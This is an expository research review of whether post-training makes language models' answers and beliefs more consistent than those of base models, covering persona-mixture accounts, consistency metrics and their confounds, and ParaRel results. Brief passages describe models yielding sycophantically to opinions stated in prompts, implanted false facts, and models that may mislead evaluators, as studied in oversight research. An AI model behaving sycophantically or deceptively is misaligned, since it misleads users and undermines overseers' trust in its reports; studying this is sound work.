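# Consistency of Beliefs and Answers in Base and Post-Trained Language Models

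## Base models, post-trained models and two explanations of consistent answers

A large language model is a neural network that computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. Developers first pretrain the network on a very large body of text, which produces a base model that continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions and answers questions. Some developers publish both versions, so researchers can ask them the same question and compare the answers.

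The base and post-trained versions of a model often differ most when the same question is worded in several ways. One example is the false claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon with the naked eye. The answers below are invented, but typical of what each version might produce.

| Wording | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| "Can you see the Great Wall of China from the Moon?" | "Yes, it is the only man-made object you can see", or a list of further quiz questions | "No, this is a common myth." |
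| "The only man-made structure visible from the Moon is" | "the Great Wall of China." | "No such structure exists, although people often name the Great Wall." |
| "Contrary to popular belief, the Great Wall of China" | "is not visible from the Moon." | "is not visible from the Moon." |
| "True or false: nobody can see the Great Wall from the Moon." | Sometimes "True", sometimes "False" | "True." |

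Unlike the base model's answers, the post-trained model's answers agree with each other. Post-training may have given the model a settled view about the Wall, or it may only have taught the model a way of replying to questions that look like trivia, leaving its understanding of the Wall as patchy as before.

### How a base model becomes an assistant

The Allen Institute for AI released a checkpoint (a saved copy of the network) from each stage of training Olmo 3, its family of open models, which makes the stages easy to see. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, many of them from web pages and academic PDFs. A "midtraining" phase of 100 billion tokens follows, with more mathematics, code and question answering, and then a phase on long documents. All three phases adjust the network to assign higher probability to the token that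 actually came next, and together they produce the base model.

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, a version that writes out its reasoning before it answers, learned from about 2.3 million examples, most of them generated by two other models. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then uses pairs of answers to the same prompt to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. In the final stage, reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For mathematics or code, the score can come from a program that checks the result. For open-ended chat, the Olmo team used another language model to score answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an older and still common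 method, people compare answers, a second network learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the language model is trained using that network's scores.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed 13 of the family's 7-billion-parameter checkpoints along three post-training lines, Think, Instruct and RL-Zero. The Instruct line starts from Think's SFT checkpoint and answers directly, while RL-Zero applies reinforcement learning straight to the base model. The variety of answers fell sharply along the Think and Instruct lines but hardly changed along RL-Zero, so the effect of post-training depends on the kind used.

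Comparisons between Olmo 3's base and post-trained checkpoints also need care. The team deliberately included instruction data and reasoning traces in midtraining, so the base checkpoint has already been trained on assistant-like data, and a comparison that starts there will miss part of the change. Ettinger and colleagues explain that in the DPO pairs for Think, the preferred answer came from a strong model, Qwen 3 32B, and the rejected one from a much weaker model in the same family, with 0.6 billion parameters. If Think's answers change at that stage, the cause is this contrast in ability rather than human preferences, so the change is poor evidence about how human approval affects a model.

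### Consistency, accuracy and belief

A model's answers are accurate if they match the facts and consistent if they agree with each other. A model that affirms the Great Wall myth however the question is worded is consistent but always wrong. A model that rejects the myth in three wordings out of four is more accurate but less consistent. Still, true answers cannot contradict each other, so a contradiction means that at least one answer is wrong.

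Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, gave this idea a general form. Let P be a relation that holds among some inputs, and let Q be the relation that must then hold among their true answers. A model f is consistent with respect to P and Q if, for all inputs,

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …).

For paraphrases, P is "these questions mean the same" and Q is "these answers are the same". For a statement and its negation, Q becomes "these answers are opposite", so a model that gives the same answer to both fails. The rule can also apply to probabilities. A model that gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup should have given it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it did not, at least one forecast was wrong, though the check does not show which. Highly skilled systems can fail such checks too. Fluri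 and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far above human level, and found positions in which rotating or mirroring the board changed its estimated chance of winning by up to 69%, even though the change could make no difference to the game. An amateur can recognise that mistake without knowing the correct evaluation.

Belief is harder to define than consistency. In a modest sense that does not require consciousness, a model believes a claim if it is disposed to treat the claim as true across contexts: it affirms the claim, rejects its negation, and relies on the claim when answering questions that depend on it. This idea comes from the dispositionalist account of belief in philosophy. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) presents Robert Stalnaker's version, in which a person believes P if they are inclined to act in ways that would generally fulfil their desires if P and everything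 else they believe were true. It is unclear what a text predictor desires, so the modest sense keeps only the part about treating a claim as true.

A disposition of this kind can be broad or narrow. *Believe It or Not* (2025) tested how widely models applied facts that researchers had implanted in them, how well those facts stood up to scrutiny, and whether the models' internal activations resembled those for other things they treat as true. One fine-tuning method did well on all three measures. Facts supplied in the prompt or added by editing the network directly were less deeply embedded, and the models often abandoned them. A single answer therefore cannot show how firmly a model is committed to it.

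It is also unclear what holds the beliefs. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) lists three candidates: the base model, one running instance of it with a particular text in its context window, and something in between, such as the model while it plays a given persona. The paper bases the choice partly on how far beliefs elicited separately from each candidate agree. In one illustration, a model reasoned for a while and was then split into independent continuations. The beliefs changed appreciably as the reasoning went on, which is a reason to distinguish an instance from the base model in at least some cases. The paper also leaves open how to interpret a model that gives an event a 60% probability and then refuses a bet on it at 2:1 odds. This matters for any consistency score, because the model may have no coherent belief about the event, or it may have one and fail to act on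 it.

### A mixture of speakers

The leading explanation of why base models contradict themselves is that they imitate different writers. Pretraining text comes from a great many people who disagree, and to predict the next word well, a network has to pick up clues about who is writing and continue as that person would. On this view, the base model has no opinion of its own about the Great Wall, and its answer can change when a new wording leads it to imitate a different writer.

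*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) demonstrates the effect with an artificial encyclopedia written in equal shares by three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has one author, whose type is not stated. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles and then sampled new ones. Of the samples, 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% a B-type author, and the remaining 36% only an O-type author. Most samples were therefore coherent individually, although the set as a whole was not. The network's internal state also encoded the author's type, which a simple linear classifier recovered at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When Andreas steered the network by starting an article from the average internal state for A-type articles,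 89% of what it produced was A-type propositions. Andreas concludes that when a corpus comes from people with incompatible beliefs, there is no reason to expect the model as a whole to hold a belief about any proposition.

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, write the same idea as a formula. If c is the context, u the next utterance, and z the unseen state of the speaker (personality, beliefs, goals), then

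p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz.

The model averages over possible speakers, each weighted by how well that speaker fits the context. This can make it contradict itself when the wording changes. Suppose, for illustration, that informed speakers deny the Great Wall claim 95% of the time and casual speakers deny it 20% of the time. A textbook-like wording makes an informed speaker 90% likely, so the model denies the claim with probability 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 87.5%. A pub-quiz wording makes an informed speaker only 30% likely, so the model denies the claim 42.5% of the time. Only the weights have changed, not how often each kind of speaker denies the claim. According to Kang and colleagues, post-training makes the personality part of z largely independent of the context, so the model answers as the same speaker across contexts. If the informed speaker had a 95% weight in both wordings,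 the model would deny the claim about 91% of the time in each.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, extend this view to conversation. They compare a chatbot to a player in twenty questions who never picks an object. Each answer is consistent with the earlier ones, and the set of possible objects shrinks as the game goes on. If the user asks what the object is and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits the answers equally well. They argue that a chatbot likewise keeps a range of characters in play and never commits to one. In their view, the base model has no authentic voice behind these characters; it is "role-play all the way down". They make an exception for a system that writes its choice into a hidden monologue, because it can then be held to that choice. This exception matters more now that many models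 reason in text before they answer.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from the AI company Anthropic, is the most developed recent statement of this view. Marks, Lindsey and Olah propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They note that a base model can already roughly simulate this character if the prompt looks like a dialogue with a helpful assistant. Part of their evidence comes from the models' internal representations. Features that researchers identify in a base model usually carry over to its post-trained version, and an "assistant axis" in the activations of post-trained models also exists in their base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional human characters. They are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the account explains, and they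 warn that features inherited from pretraining may just be the easiest to find.

The mixture view explains contradictions between texts much better than contradictions within one, because a model can contradict itself while writing as a single speaker. Andreas's own first example is a passage from an early post-trained version of GPT-3 in which the narrator never ate grilled cheese before her mother died, but then remembers her mother always making it for her as a child. A change of speaker doesn't explain this contradiction. Marks and colleagues report something similar in a much later assistant, Claude Haiku 4.5. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, it worked out in its reasoning that the sum was right, began its answer with "No", and then corrected itself. They suspect that the model has a strong habit of answering "No" to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic, and suggest that it was trying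 to portray a character who is both knowledgeable and prone to saying no.

### Belief unification and surface uniformity

Two hypotheses could explain why post-trained models give more consistent answers. Belief unification holds that post-training gives the model one coherent set of commitments, which governs its answers in every context. Surface uniformity holds that post-training makes the outputs more alike but leaves the underlying commitments no more coherent than before. Persona selection is compatible with either hypothesis, because the selected character may have views on many subjects, including the Great Wall, or only a manner of speaking.

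The hypotheses predict different results on five tests. One uses probes, which are simple classifiers that researchers train on a network's internal activations to determine, for example, whether a statement is true.

| Test | Belief unification | Surface uniformity |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | The answer stays the same even in formats far from ordinary questions, such as fiction or code comments | The answer stays the same in familiar formats and scatters elsewhere |
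| Negation | "Yes" to a claim becomes "no" to its negation | A favourite reply survives the negation, such as "No, that is a myth" to both |
| Forced change of view | The model can argue another view on request and returns to its own afterwards | The requested view carries over into later answers |
| Challenge | Evidence can move the answer, bare disagreement cannot | Bare disagreement is enough |
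| Internal probes | One signal for truth works across contexts and drives the answers | The internal signals stay as divided as in the base model |

Rewording the question seems to be the simplest test, but consistency across wordings is easy to confuse with sharpness, meaning how much of the probability lies on the most likely answer. Suppose post-training left the mixture of speakers alone and only sharpened each distribution, say by squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to add up to one. In the invented example, the chance of a denial rises from 87.5% to 98% in the textbook wording and falls from 42.5% to 35% in the quiz wording. Answers to either wording become steadier when it is repeated, but the chance that one textbook answer and one quiz answer conflict rises from 56% to 64%. Repeating one wording is therefore no substitute for testing several.

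A forced change of view is the hardest of the five to interpret. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that models readily treat the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. When an answer changes, the model may have changed its belief, adopted a role, or started to mislead, and its behavior looks much the same in all three cases.

Early evidence on how models respond to challenge leans towards surface uniformity. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and found that post-training barely changed how the model retrieves the answer but amplified components, already present in the base model, that carry an opinion stated in the prompt. To compare the two versions, the researchers had to drop the phrase "I believe the answer is", because the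 base model has no fixed convention about who "I" refers to, which is roughly what one would expect on the mixture view.

The evidence from probes doesn't fit either explanation neatly. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six open-weight base models with their post-trained versions. In every model, probes could tell true statements from false ones almost perfectly, with or without a negation. Several base models didn't use this information when answering about negated statements, and post-training corrected this. So these models already represented whether the statements were true after pretraining, and later learned to report it. If belief is a disposition, that still counts as a gain in belief, since information that never affects what a model does is hardly a commitment. But post-training didn't help on every task. When the same models judged whether a German text came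 from a human or an AI, their answers on average distinguished the two less well after post-training, although probes again separated them well.

Both hypotheses may be partly true. A model could have settled commitments about geography but only a uniform tone about politics. It could also give the same answer when a question is reworded but change it when the user shows disapproval.

### Agreement as evidence when nobody can check the answer

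Which hypothesis is closer to the truth matters most for oversight. Nobody can check some answers when they are given, such as long-range forecasts, philosophical judgements and the outputs of systems more capable than their supervisors. Fluri and colleagues proposed consistency checks for these cases because a person can see that two answers conflict without knowing the right one. A failed check proves there is an error, but a passed check proves very little. Consistency checks might also expose dishonest answers, but this relies on the explicit assumption by Fluri and colleagues that it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth. Caspar Oesterheld has looked at rewarding models for consistency to make them better at philosophy. In a preliminary experiment, 32 models rated critiques on conceptual topics, along with slightly reworded versions of the same critiques. The better judges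 tended to be more consistent, but the correlation was only 0.38, and one of the most consistent models was the small GPT-4.1 Nano. A model that gives everything nearly the same rating will also look consistent unless the score corrects for it. If post-training unifies beliefs, agreement among a model's answers at least indicates what the model treats as true, rightly or wrongly. If post-training only makes the answers uniform on the surface, ten matching answers may all come from one habit and deserve about as much weight as a single answer, and rewarding consistency would strengthen that habit.

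## How consistency is scored and why scores can mislead

Researchers score consistency in several ways, and the choice of score can determine whether the base or the post-trained version of a model looks more consistent. Most scores start from the probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers. In the formulas below, p₁(a) is the probability of answer a under one wording of a question, and p₂(a) is its probability under another.

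### Four common scores

Top-answer agreement looks only at the most likely answer to each wording. For n wordings, where aᵢ* is the most likely answer to wording i, it is the share of pairs of wordings whose top answers match:

A_top = (number of pairs i < j with aᵢ* = aⱼ*) ÷ (n(n − 1)/2).

Four wordings make six pairs. A model whose top answer is "no" to three wordings and "yes" to the fourth has three matching pairs, so it scores 50%.

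Sampled agreement is the chance that two randomly drawn answers, one to each wording, are the same:

A_sample = Σₐ p₁(a) p₂(a).

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses this quantity to compare two models, but it works equally well for comparing one model's answers to two wordings of a question. If the two wordings are identical, the quantity is the probability that the model gives the same answer twice.

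Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far apart two distributions are. It uses entropy, H(p) = −Σₐ p(a) log₂ p(a), which is 0 bits when one answer has all the probability and 1 bit when two answers share it equally. If m is the average of p₁ and p₂, then

JSD(p₁, p₂) = H(m) − ½[H(p₁) + H(p₂)].

The result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 bit for distributions with no answer in common, so a low divergence counts as consistent.

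Accuracy spread is the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across prompts. If Aᵢ is the accuracy on a whole benchmark with prompt i, and Ā is the average over n prompts, then

spread = √[(1/n) Σᵢ (Aᵢ − Ā)²].

This score doesn't compare individual answers. A model that gets questions 1 to 70 right with one prompt and questions 31 to 100 right with another has a spread of zero, although 60 of its 100 answers went from right to wrong or the reverse. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven post-trained models with 12 prompt templates each. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the spread for Google's Gemma-2 was only 0.005 when another language model graded the answers. But when people checked its answers to a sample of 50 questions, they found that Gemma-2 got 14% of the questions right with some templates and wrong with others.

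### How sharpness changes the scores

Suppose a base model answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question 60% of the time and its post-trained version does so 98% of the time, however the question is worded. Two samples from the base model agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%. Two samples from the post-trained model agree with probability 0.98² + 0.02², or 96%. Both models have the same most likely answer and wording affects neither, so the whole gap comes from sharpness, which is how concentrated a model's probability is on one answer.

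Now suppose both models reverse their answer when the question is reworded. The base model goes from 55% "yes" to 45%, and the post-trained model from 95% to 5%. The divergence is about 0.007 bits for the base model and 0.71 bits for the post-trained one, roughly a hundred times as much. The base model looks almost perfectly consistent by this score, but only because its initial preference was so weak.

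| Case | "Yes" in wording 1 | "Yes" in wording 2 | Top-answer agreement | Sampled agreement | Divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, same favourite | 60% | 60% | 100% | 52% | 0 |
| Sharp, same favourite | 98% | 98% | 100% | 96% | 0 |
| Flat, reversed | 55% | 45% | 0% | 49.5% | 0.007 |
| Sharp, reversed | 95% | 5% | 0% | 9.5% | 0.71 |

Sampled agreement therefore gives a sharper model a higher score when the favourite stays the same, but a much lower one when the favourite changes. Divergence makes flatter models look more consistent. Top-answer agreement gives the flat and the sharp model the same score in both situations, but it treats a near-tie as a firm answer. Goel and colleagues give the example of distributions of 49–51 and 51–49, which count as a complete disagreement although they are nearly identical. Distributions of 99–1 and 51–49 count as agreement.

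Near-ties between options account for many of the answer changes that researchers observe. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) tested 41 open-weight models on multiple-choice questions, changing only the order of the options. For each question, it measured the gap in probability between the top two options in the original order. In a random pair of one question whose answer changed and one whose answer stayed the same, the question whose answer changed had the smaller gap about 85% of the time. A base model that spreads probability almost evenly across the options may therefore change its top answer often without having been committed to any of them.

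Scores based on the logarithm of a probability are also sensitive to sharpness. *POSIX* (2024) introduced a prompt sensitivity index that rises when the log-likelihood of the same response varies between wordings. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) used this index and found that conventionally instruction-tuned models were often more sensitive than their own base models, as Llama-3-8B was with every training dataset. Some of this increase could come from sharpening alone, rather than from instruction tuning making models less consistent. Squaring the probabilities, as in the earlier Great Wall example, doubles the difference in log-odds between two wordings without changing which answer is most likely under either.

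### Controls for sharpness, chance and accuracy

The simplest way to control for sharpness is to adjust the temperature, a setting that reshapes a distribution before the model samples from it:

p_T(a) = p(a)^(1/T) ÷ Σ_b p(b)^(1/T).

A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution, so researchers can lower the base model's temperature until its average entropy equals that of the post-trained model before comparing the two. In the first example, a temperature of about 0.10 turns the base model's 60–40 split into 98–2, and its sampled agreement rises to 96%. In the second, a temperature of about 0.07 turns 55–45 into 95–5, and the divergence rises to 0.71 bits. The differences between the versions disappear because the two invented models differ only in sharpness.

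Running a base model and its tuned version at the same temperature does not make their outputs equally random. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) found that temperature affected the outputs of the base model OLMoE more than those of the instruction-tuned models Mixtral and Qwen. It suggests that tuned models put so much probability on one output that random sampling still selects it. However, the three models are unrelated, so some of the difference may have nothing to do with tuning.

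Temperature matching also has limits. A single setting matches sharpness only on average, so it can leave the base model too flat on some questions and too sharp on others. Changing the temperature also never changes which answer is most likely, whereas post-training can. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), which examined how models choose numbers, found that instruction tuning lowered the entropy of the answers in every pair of models it measured, but the base model's answers did not indicate which number the tuned model would favour. Such a change in the most likely answer remains visible after matching, which is useful because sharpening alone cannot explain it.

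Agreement also needs a correction for chance. The usual formula is

κ = (A − A_chance) ÷ (1 − A_chance),

which is 0 for agreement at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) uses a different chance level for each test format, with one half for yes-or-no judgements. On such a test, raw agreement of 80% becomes 60%. With four equally likely options, where chance is 25%, the same 80% becomes 73%.

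The right chance level depends on how often the model gives each answer, as well as on the number of options. Suppose a model answers "yes" 95% of the time whatever the question. Two of its answers agree 90.5% of the time, which becomes a corrected score of 81% if the chance level is set at 50%. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) compares automatic graders with human ones using Scott's π, which calculates the chance level from how often each answer occurs. For this model, that gives a chance level of 90.5% and a corrected score of zero. Scott's π is safer for comparing base and post-trained models, because surface uniformity predicts that a model will favour one reply regardless of the question.

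Higher accuracy also raises agreement. Goel and colleagues note that two unrelated models, each 90% accurate, agree on at least 81% of questions because both are right on that many. At 50% accuracy, the minimum is 25%. Ok and colleagues derive a similar limit for a single model. If a model sees a question's K options in K different orders and its answer changes, at least one of its answers must be wrong. With average accuracy A, the share of questions whose answer changes is therefore at most K(1 − A), or 40% for four options and 90% accuracy. Across their models and benchmarks, this share fell as accuracy rose, with a rank correlation of −0.95, and the association held even where the limit had no effect. If post-training makes a model more accurate, its answers should therefore become more consistent even if its commitments are no more unified.

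One remedy is to compare only questions that both versions answer correctly. Researchers have to select these questions with one wording and score the versions on others, since a model that is right in every wording is consistent by definition. Some questions on which a model is almost evenly split between answers will still pass the filter by luck. A base model that gives the right answer 55% probability in the selection wording may give it 45% in the next, while a model that puts most of its probability on one answer is more likely to have a real preference if it passes. The remaining questions also tend to be easy, and questions of value have no correct answer to select by.

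### Prompts that suit only one version

None of these controls helps if the two versions receive different inputs. A base model does best with a statement to complete or a few worked examples to imitate. A chat model is trained on conversations in a template that marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026) followed the usual practice of giving instruction-tuned models a direct question, in their chat template if they had one, and giving base models a statement to complete.

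Using different prompt formats for base and post-trained models is hard to avoid. When *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) gave chat-formatted prompts to Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the model produced gibberish. The paper switched to plain prompts for the base model and then compared the words the two versions used to answer introspective questions. The word "philosophy" appeared in fewer than 9% of the base model's answers and 34% of the post-trained model's. The paper acknowledges that this comparison mixes the effects of post-training and the template, and that giving the base model worked examples in a matching format would have been cleaner.

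*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) combined 12 prompt templates with 500 examples from each of several datasets. In every model tested except two small versions of GPT-2, the choice of template explained more of the variation in next-token scores than the choice of question did. If the base and post-trained versions of a model see different templates, a large difference between their answers could come from the template alone.

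Worked examples help base models follow the expected format, and *APTBench* (2025) uses three of them for most tasks to extract answers reliably. But they also change what the model does. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) concludes that worked examples help base models, although its results are mixed. It gave five base models 20 attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. On a medical calculation benchmark, worked examples raised the score of Qwen3-8B from 52% to 72% but lowered that of Llama-3B from 62% to 46%. Across that benchmark and one of school mathematics, five of the ten scores rose and five fell. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025) calls a direct comparison of base and instruction-tuned models unfair because a base model sees only a handful of examples of the task, while an instruction-tuned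 model may have trained on a great many. The paper therefore focused on whether the two kinds of model succeed at the same tasks.

Using identical prompts can be just as unfair. *The Paradox of Robustness* (Chun and Elkins, 2026) tested whether emotional stories sway models in decisions that should follow fixed rules, such as refusing a mortgage to an applicant whose credit score is below 680. The models had to list their decision and the rules behind it in a structured format. The base version of Qwen3 8B broke this format in 68.3% of its outputs, compared with 0.2% for two instruction-tuned models given the same prompts. Chun and Elkins interpret this as evidence that resistance to emotional stories comes from instruction tuning.

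The comparison can't support that conclusion because the instruction-tuned models, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3 8B Instruct, come from other developers and differ from the base model, Qwen3 8B, in pretraining as well as post-training. A matched comparison would have used the post-trained version of Qwen3 8B. The base model also could not reliably follow the format, and only 152 of its 480 answers were valid. Among these, the emotional story changed the approval rate by an estimated −2.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −17.6 to +13.9, so the data are compatible with no effect or with a large effect in either direction.

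Format failures make consistency hard to score. If only 31.7% of outputs are valid and failures are independent, both outputs in a pair will be valid about 10% of the time. Counting the other pairs as disagreements would make the base model look very inconsistent, while dropping them would leave a small and possibly unrepresentative sample. A looser format might avoid the problem. When Chun and Elkins let eight post-trained models answer in ordinary prose, format failures fell from 6% to zero, and the emotional stories still had no clear effect.

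No single prompt is neutral between the base and post-trained versions. A stronger comparison would test both in one plain format, then test each in the format that suits it best, and rely only on differences that appear in both tests.

### Option order and free answers

Multiple-choice questions avoid many format problems, since researchers can read the probability of each option letter directly and need no written reply. But models often favour certain letters. Ok and colleagues measured this by rotating the options so that each one appeared once in every position. Their flip rate is the share of questions for which the chosen option changes:

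flip rate = (number of questions whose chosen option changes with the order) ÷ (number of questions).

The count is based on the text of the chosen option, not its letter. In one example, Phi-3-mini was asked which type of energy a radiator gives off (heat, light, solar or electrical). It chose A in all four orderings of the options, and so gave four different answers. If the options had stayed in one order, always choosing A would have looked consistent.

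Many paraphrase tests keep the answer options in the same order. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) reworded the questions of six benchmarks and left the options in place. Its 34 models included one matched pair, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-Nemo. The base version averaged 24% accuracy, about what guessing would achieve with four options, and the instruction-tuned version averaged 63%. Five other models scored almost exactly the same as the base model on every benchmark, which suggests that all six were choosing one option number nearly every time. The prompt asked for a bare number and gave no worked examples, so the low scores probably reflect a failure with the format more than a lack of knowledge. A model that always chooses the same number would have perfect paraphrase consistency.

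Correcting for the order of answer options can also mislead. Ok and colleagues combined each order with its reverse and chose the option with the highest combined probability. This cut the flip rate by about a third and raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points. However, the share of questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer in every order rose by 6.2 points, so much of the added consistency came from repeating wrong answers.

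Free answers avoid the option letters but need a grader. Hua and colleagues argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from rigid grading. When they scored Gemma-2 by the probabilities of the answer options, its accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 templates. The spread was 0.28, compared with the 0.005 mentioned earlier, when a language model judged whether written answers to the same benchmark and templates were right. Some earlier findings may therefore overstate the problem. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) covered 20 models, 39 tasks and about 6.5 million test instances, and reported that small changes to the instructions could reorder the rankings of models, but many of its tasks required an exact match with the expected text.

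Rigid grading can't explain all the inconsistency. In Hua and colleagues' human check of six benchmarks, 27% of questions still had answers that were right with some templates and wrong with others. A language-model grader that only marks answers right or wrong will also treat two different wrong answers as the same. Goel and colleagues found that language-model graders gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. As graders are normally post-trained models, they may favour the post-trained version over the base model. Scoring the base model by probabilities and its post-trained version with a grader would be worse still, because the difference between the two methods could be larger than any effect of post-training.

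### Which models researchers can compare

A matched comparison needs both the base and post-trained versions of a model, but the leading laboratories do not publish the base versions of their strongest models. Almost all the evidence therefore comes from open-weight families such as Llama, Qwen, Gemma and OLMo. The 41 models that Ok and colleagues tested include 13 matched pairs, all from families released in 2024, and the largest model in these pairs has 70 billion parameters. Readers can also mistake the study's four Qwen3 models for base models because their names lack "Instruct". They are post-trained, and Qwen3 marks its base models with the suffix "Base".

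Closed models can be tested for consistency, but without the base version nobody can tell how much of that consistency came from post-training. Mizrahi and colleagues left closed models out of their main evaluation partly because providers reportedly alter prompts in undisclosed ways before they reach the model. Closed models may also answer the same prompt differently each time. Ok and colleagues asked three of OpenAI's models the same questions twice in one order and then in other orders. GPT-5.6 Terra changed 6.2% of its answers when the order stayed the same and 6.7% when it changed, and GPT-6.1 Sol changed under 2% in both cases. Only GPT-6 Luna was clearly sensitive to order, changing 16.8% of its answers when the order stayed the same and 21.0% when it changed. Without the repeated questions, nearly all of these changes would have looked like sensitivity to order.

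If a provider does not reveal probabilities, researchers have to estimate them from samples, which adds another source of error. If a model gives "yes" a 60% probability however a question is worded, the true divergence is zero. But the divergence estimated from ten samples per wording will average roughly 0.04 bits, over five times the value for the flat model that reversed its answer.

These gaps limit how far the results of paired comparisons apply to the most capable assistants. Those assistants received more elaborate post-training than most open-weight models, and that training could unify their commitments more or only make their outputs more uniform.

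## Factual questions asked in different words

Rewording a factual question does not change its right answer, so factual questions are a natural first test of whether post-training makes answers more consistent. The main paired comparison, from 2024, found that instruction tuning (the most common form of supervised fine-tuning) usually improves consistency, but only by a few percentage points. Later studies disagree about whether it helps at all, partly because they measured consistency differently.

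### The ParaRel test

*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) introduced ParaRel, a set of fill-in-the-blank sentences. One relation in the set links a television series to the network that first showed it. Two of its wordings are "Seinfeld originally aired on" and "Seinfeld premiered on", each followed by the blank. A model is inconsistent if it answers NBC to the first and ABC to the second.

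The set covers 38 relations, such as where a person was born or whom they work for, with 328 wordings. Experts wrote or checked every wording, and graduate students who compared a sample judged that the wordings meant the same in 95.5% of cases. The consistency score is top-answer agreement on 31 of the relations. It excludes the other seven because they have several right answers. For example, a model that names Albania as a neighbour of Greece for one wording and Bulgaria for another has not contradicted itself.

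ParaRel also limits the possible answers. A base model could sensibly continue "Seinfeld premiered on" with a date, so Elazar and colleagues let the model choose only among answers that are correct for some subject of the same relation, in this case a list of networks. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023) kept this restriction in ParaRel*, its revised version of the test. The restriction prevents many of the base-model format failures described earlier, but it also makes the test easier, so models would probably contradict themselves more often if they could answer freely.

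The first results came from BERT and similar models, which are far smaller than current ones, learn by filling gaps in text, and had no post-training. BERT-large gave the right answer for 48.1% of facts in their standard wording, but was right in every wording for only 29.5%. Its answers to two wordings of the same fact matched 61.1% of the time. This consistency was 65.2% for facts it got right in at least one wording, so about a third of the pairs conflicted even on facts it could apparently recall. Always giving the most common answer for each relation would be 100% consistent but only 23.1% accurate.

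### LLaMA-7B and ten instruction-tuned versions

Fierro, Li and Søgaard (2024), in *Does Instruction Tuning Make LLMs More Consistent?*, applied ParaRel to Meta's base model LLaMA-7B and to ten instruction-tuned versions of it. Another team had trained and formatted all ten in the same way, so they differ mainly in their training data. The datasets include Dolly, about 15,000 instructions written by employees of the software company Databricks; ShareGPT, about 160,000 conversations that users had with ChatGPT; Alpaca, 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model; and Flan V2, which turns existing datasets into instructions with hand-written templates. Such data often contain the same request in many forms, so Fierro and colleagues expected that training on them would make a model less sensitive to wording.

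They also tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on subjects from law to mathematics, with three differently worded introductions. In the table, "spread" is the gap, in percentage points, between a model's best and worst accuracy across the three introductions. Other studies use "spread" to mean the standard deviation.

| Tuning data | ParaRel accuracy | ParaRel consistency | MMLU accuracy | MMLU spread |
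|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 71.8% | 81.9% | 31.1% | 1.6 |
| Open Assistant | 69.6% | 80.5% | 33.6% | 1.1 |
| CoT | 70.5% | 81.9% | 42.3% | 0.7 |
| Flan V2 | 71.8% | 82.3% | 45.2% | 0.3 |
| Dolly | 73.6% | 83.0% | 37.7% | 0.5 |
| Baize | 71.6% | 83.8% | 41.2% | 0.5 |
| ShareGPT | 72.0% | 83.8% | 45.3% | 0.3 |
| SuperNI | 72.7% | 84.1% | 44.3% | 0.2 |
| Alpaca | 72.5% | 84.5% | 42.1% | 0.4 |
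| GPT4-Alpaca | 73.2% | 84.5% | 42.6% | 0.3 |
| Unnatural Instructions | 72.2% | 84.8% | 43.7% | 0.7 |

The ParaRel figures are averages over three prompts. The base model's consistency had a standard deviation of 1.4 points across its prompts, and Fierro and colleagues treat only larger differences as meaningful. By that rule, six of the ten tuned models were more consistent than the base model, and the other four were not meaningfully different. The largest gain, from 81.9% to 84.8%, removes about one in six of the base model's conflicts. This effect is small, but the base model had limited room to improve because its answers already matched four times out of five.

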